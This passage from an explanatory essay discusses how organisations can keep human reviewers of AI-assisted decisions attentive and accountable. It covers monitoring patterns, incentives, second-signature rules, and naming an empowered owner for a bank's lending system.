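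Patterns are more informative than single figures. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviewers who spend less time per case while approving just as many, who take no longer over complicated cases, or who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These patterns can also have innocent causes, since an officer may be faster because she has learned the job and may overrule the software less because it has improved. An organisation could sensibly use the patterns to choose which decisions to ask about, but using them to set bonuses would encourage people to fake them. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that the monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.

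Changing the incentives might make some of this monitoring unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing volume targets and choosing reviewers who gain nothing from an approval. Spatola similarly argues that productivity targets and lack of time encourage people to accept a system's output routinely. The bank could also ask the loan officer for a one-sentence reason for each decision, whether or not she overrules the software. At 30 seconds each, the reasons would take her half an hour a day, and she would soon be tempted to paste "income insufficient" into every refusal.

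### A second signature

Some companies have a more experienced person approve AI-assisted work. According to The Straits Times, Amazon has reportedly said that junior and mid-level software engineers need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. This rule gives the final decision to someone who is more likely to understand the code and can refuse it.

It also shifts the shortage of time to the senior engineer. Suppose she supervises five juniors who each submit one change a day, and each review takes 20 minutes. She spends an hour and 40 minutes a day on reviews. If AI lets each junior submit three changes a day, she needs five hours, so she has to neglect her own work, delay theirs or read faster.

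Two people can also rely on each other to check the work. The junior may submit code he hasn't read because a senior will check it, and she may skim it because she assumes he has read it. The students who monitored a flight in pairs did no better than those who worked alone. In one of Le and Kunz's experiments, complacent people were less willing to check the AI's work if they imagined their job was closely tied to a team's, but not if they imagined working independently. This suggests giving each signature a separate meaning. The junior could sign that he has run the code and can explain it, and the senior could sign that the change is safe to release.

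### Who owns the decision?

Heilbrunn (2026), in *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, describes a credit decision to which an officer, her manager, data scientists and executives all contribute, but which none of them fully understands. Organisations often respond by keeping better records, but Heilbrunn objects that this replaces accountability with auditability, the ability to reconstruct a decision and verify that people followed the procedure. A company may know which version of the model produced a score and exactly when an officer approved it, yet have nobody who can justify the decision and answer for its consequences. He wants organisations to keep identifiable people who are able, and expected, to question the system's recommendations.

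He goes further and claims that responsibility becomes harder to locate as organisations get better at auditing. He offers no data for this, and complicated systems could cause both trends. Records can also help locate responsibility. If a log shows that the officer spent eight seconds on the plumber's file, and a memo shows that her manager had just raised her quota from 40 to 60, the bank has good reason to question the manager too. Written reasons are less useful if the software drafts them, because they reveal little about what the officer thought.

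MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* proposes "narrative responsibility" as an alternative to looking for a single culprit. An organisation works out the story behind a failure, divides responsibility among the teams involved and makes reflection part of everyday work. In the plumber's case, the story would include the chart that showed only five months of income, the quota and the extra paperwork for overruling the recommendation, as well as the officer's click. This is more likely to prevent the next mistake than blaming the officer alone. But if each team answers only for its own part, there may still be nobody who can answer to the plumber for the whole decision.

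A bank could use this approach and still name one owner for the lending system, such as its head of consumer lending. Other people would keep their own duties, and the officer would still have to say what she did with the plumber's file. The owner would have to explain why the bank used the software in that way, and would need the power to refuse a new version, reduce the number of files per officer, pay for more reviewers and switch the system off. If the plumber complained, the owner could reopen his application and have someone check the bank's other refusals of self-employed applicants.

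An organisation can also easily avoid responsibility by naming an owner who has little power. A bank could choose a junior manager with no budget, who would be a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures she had little control over. Before accepting her as the owner, a regulator could ask what she can stop without anyone else's permission and whether she has ever stopped anything.
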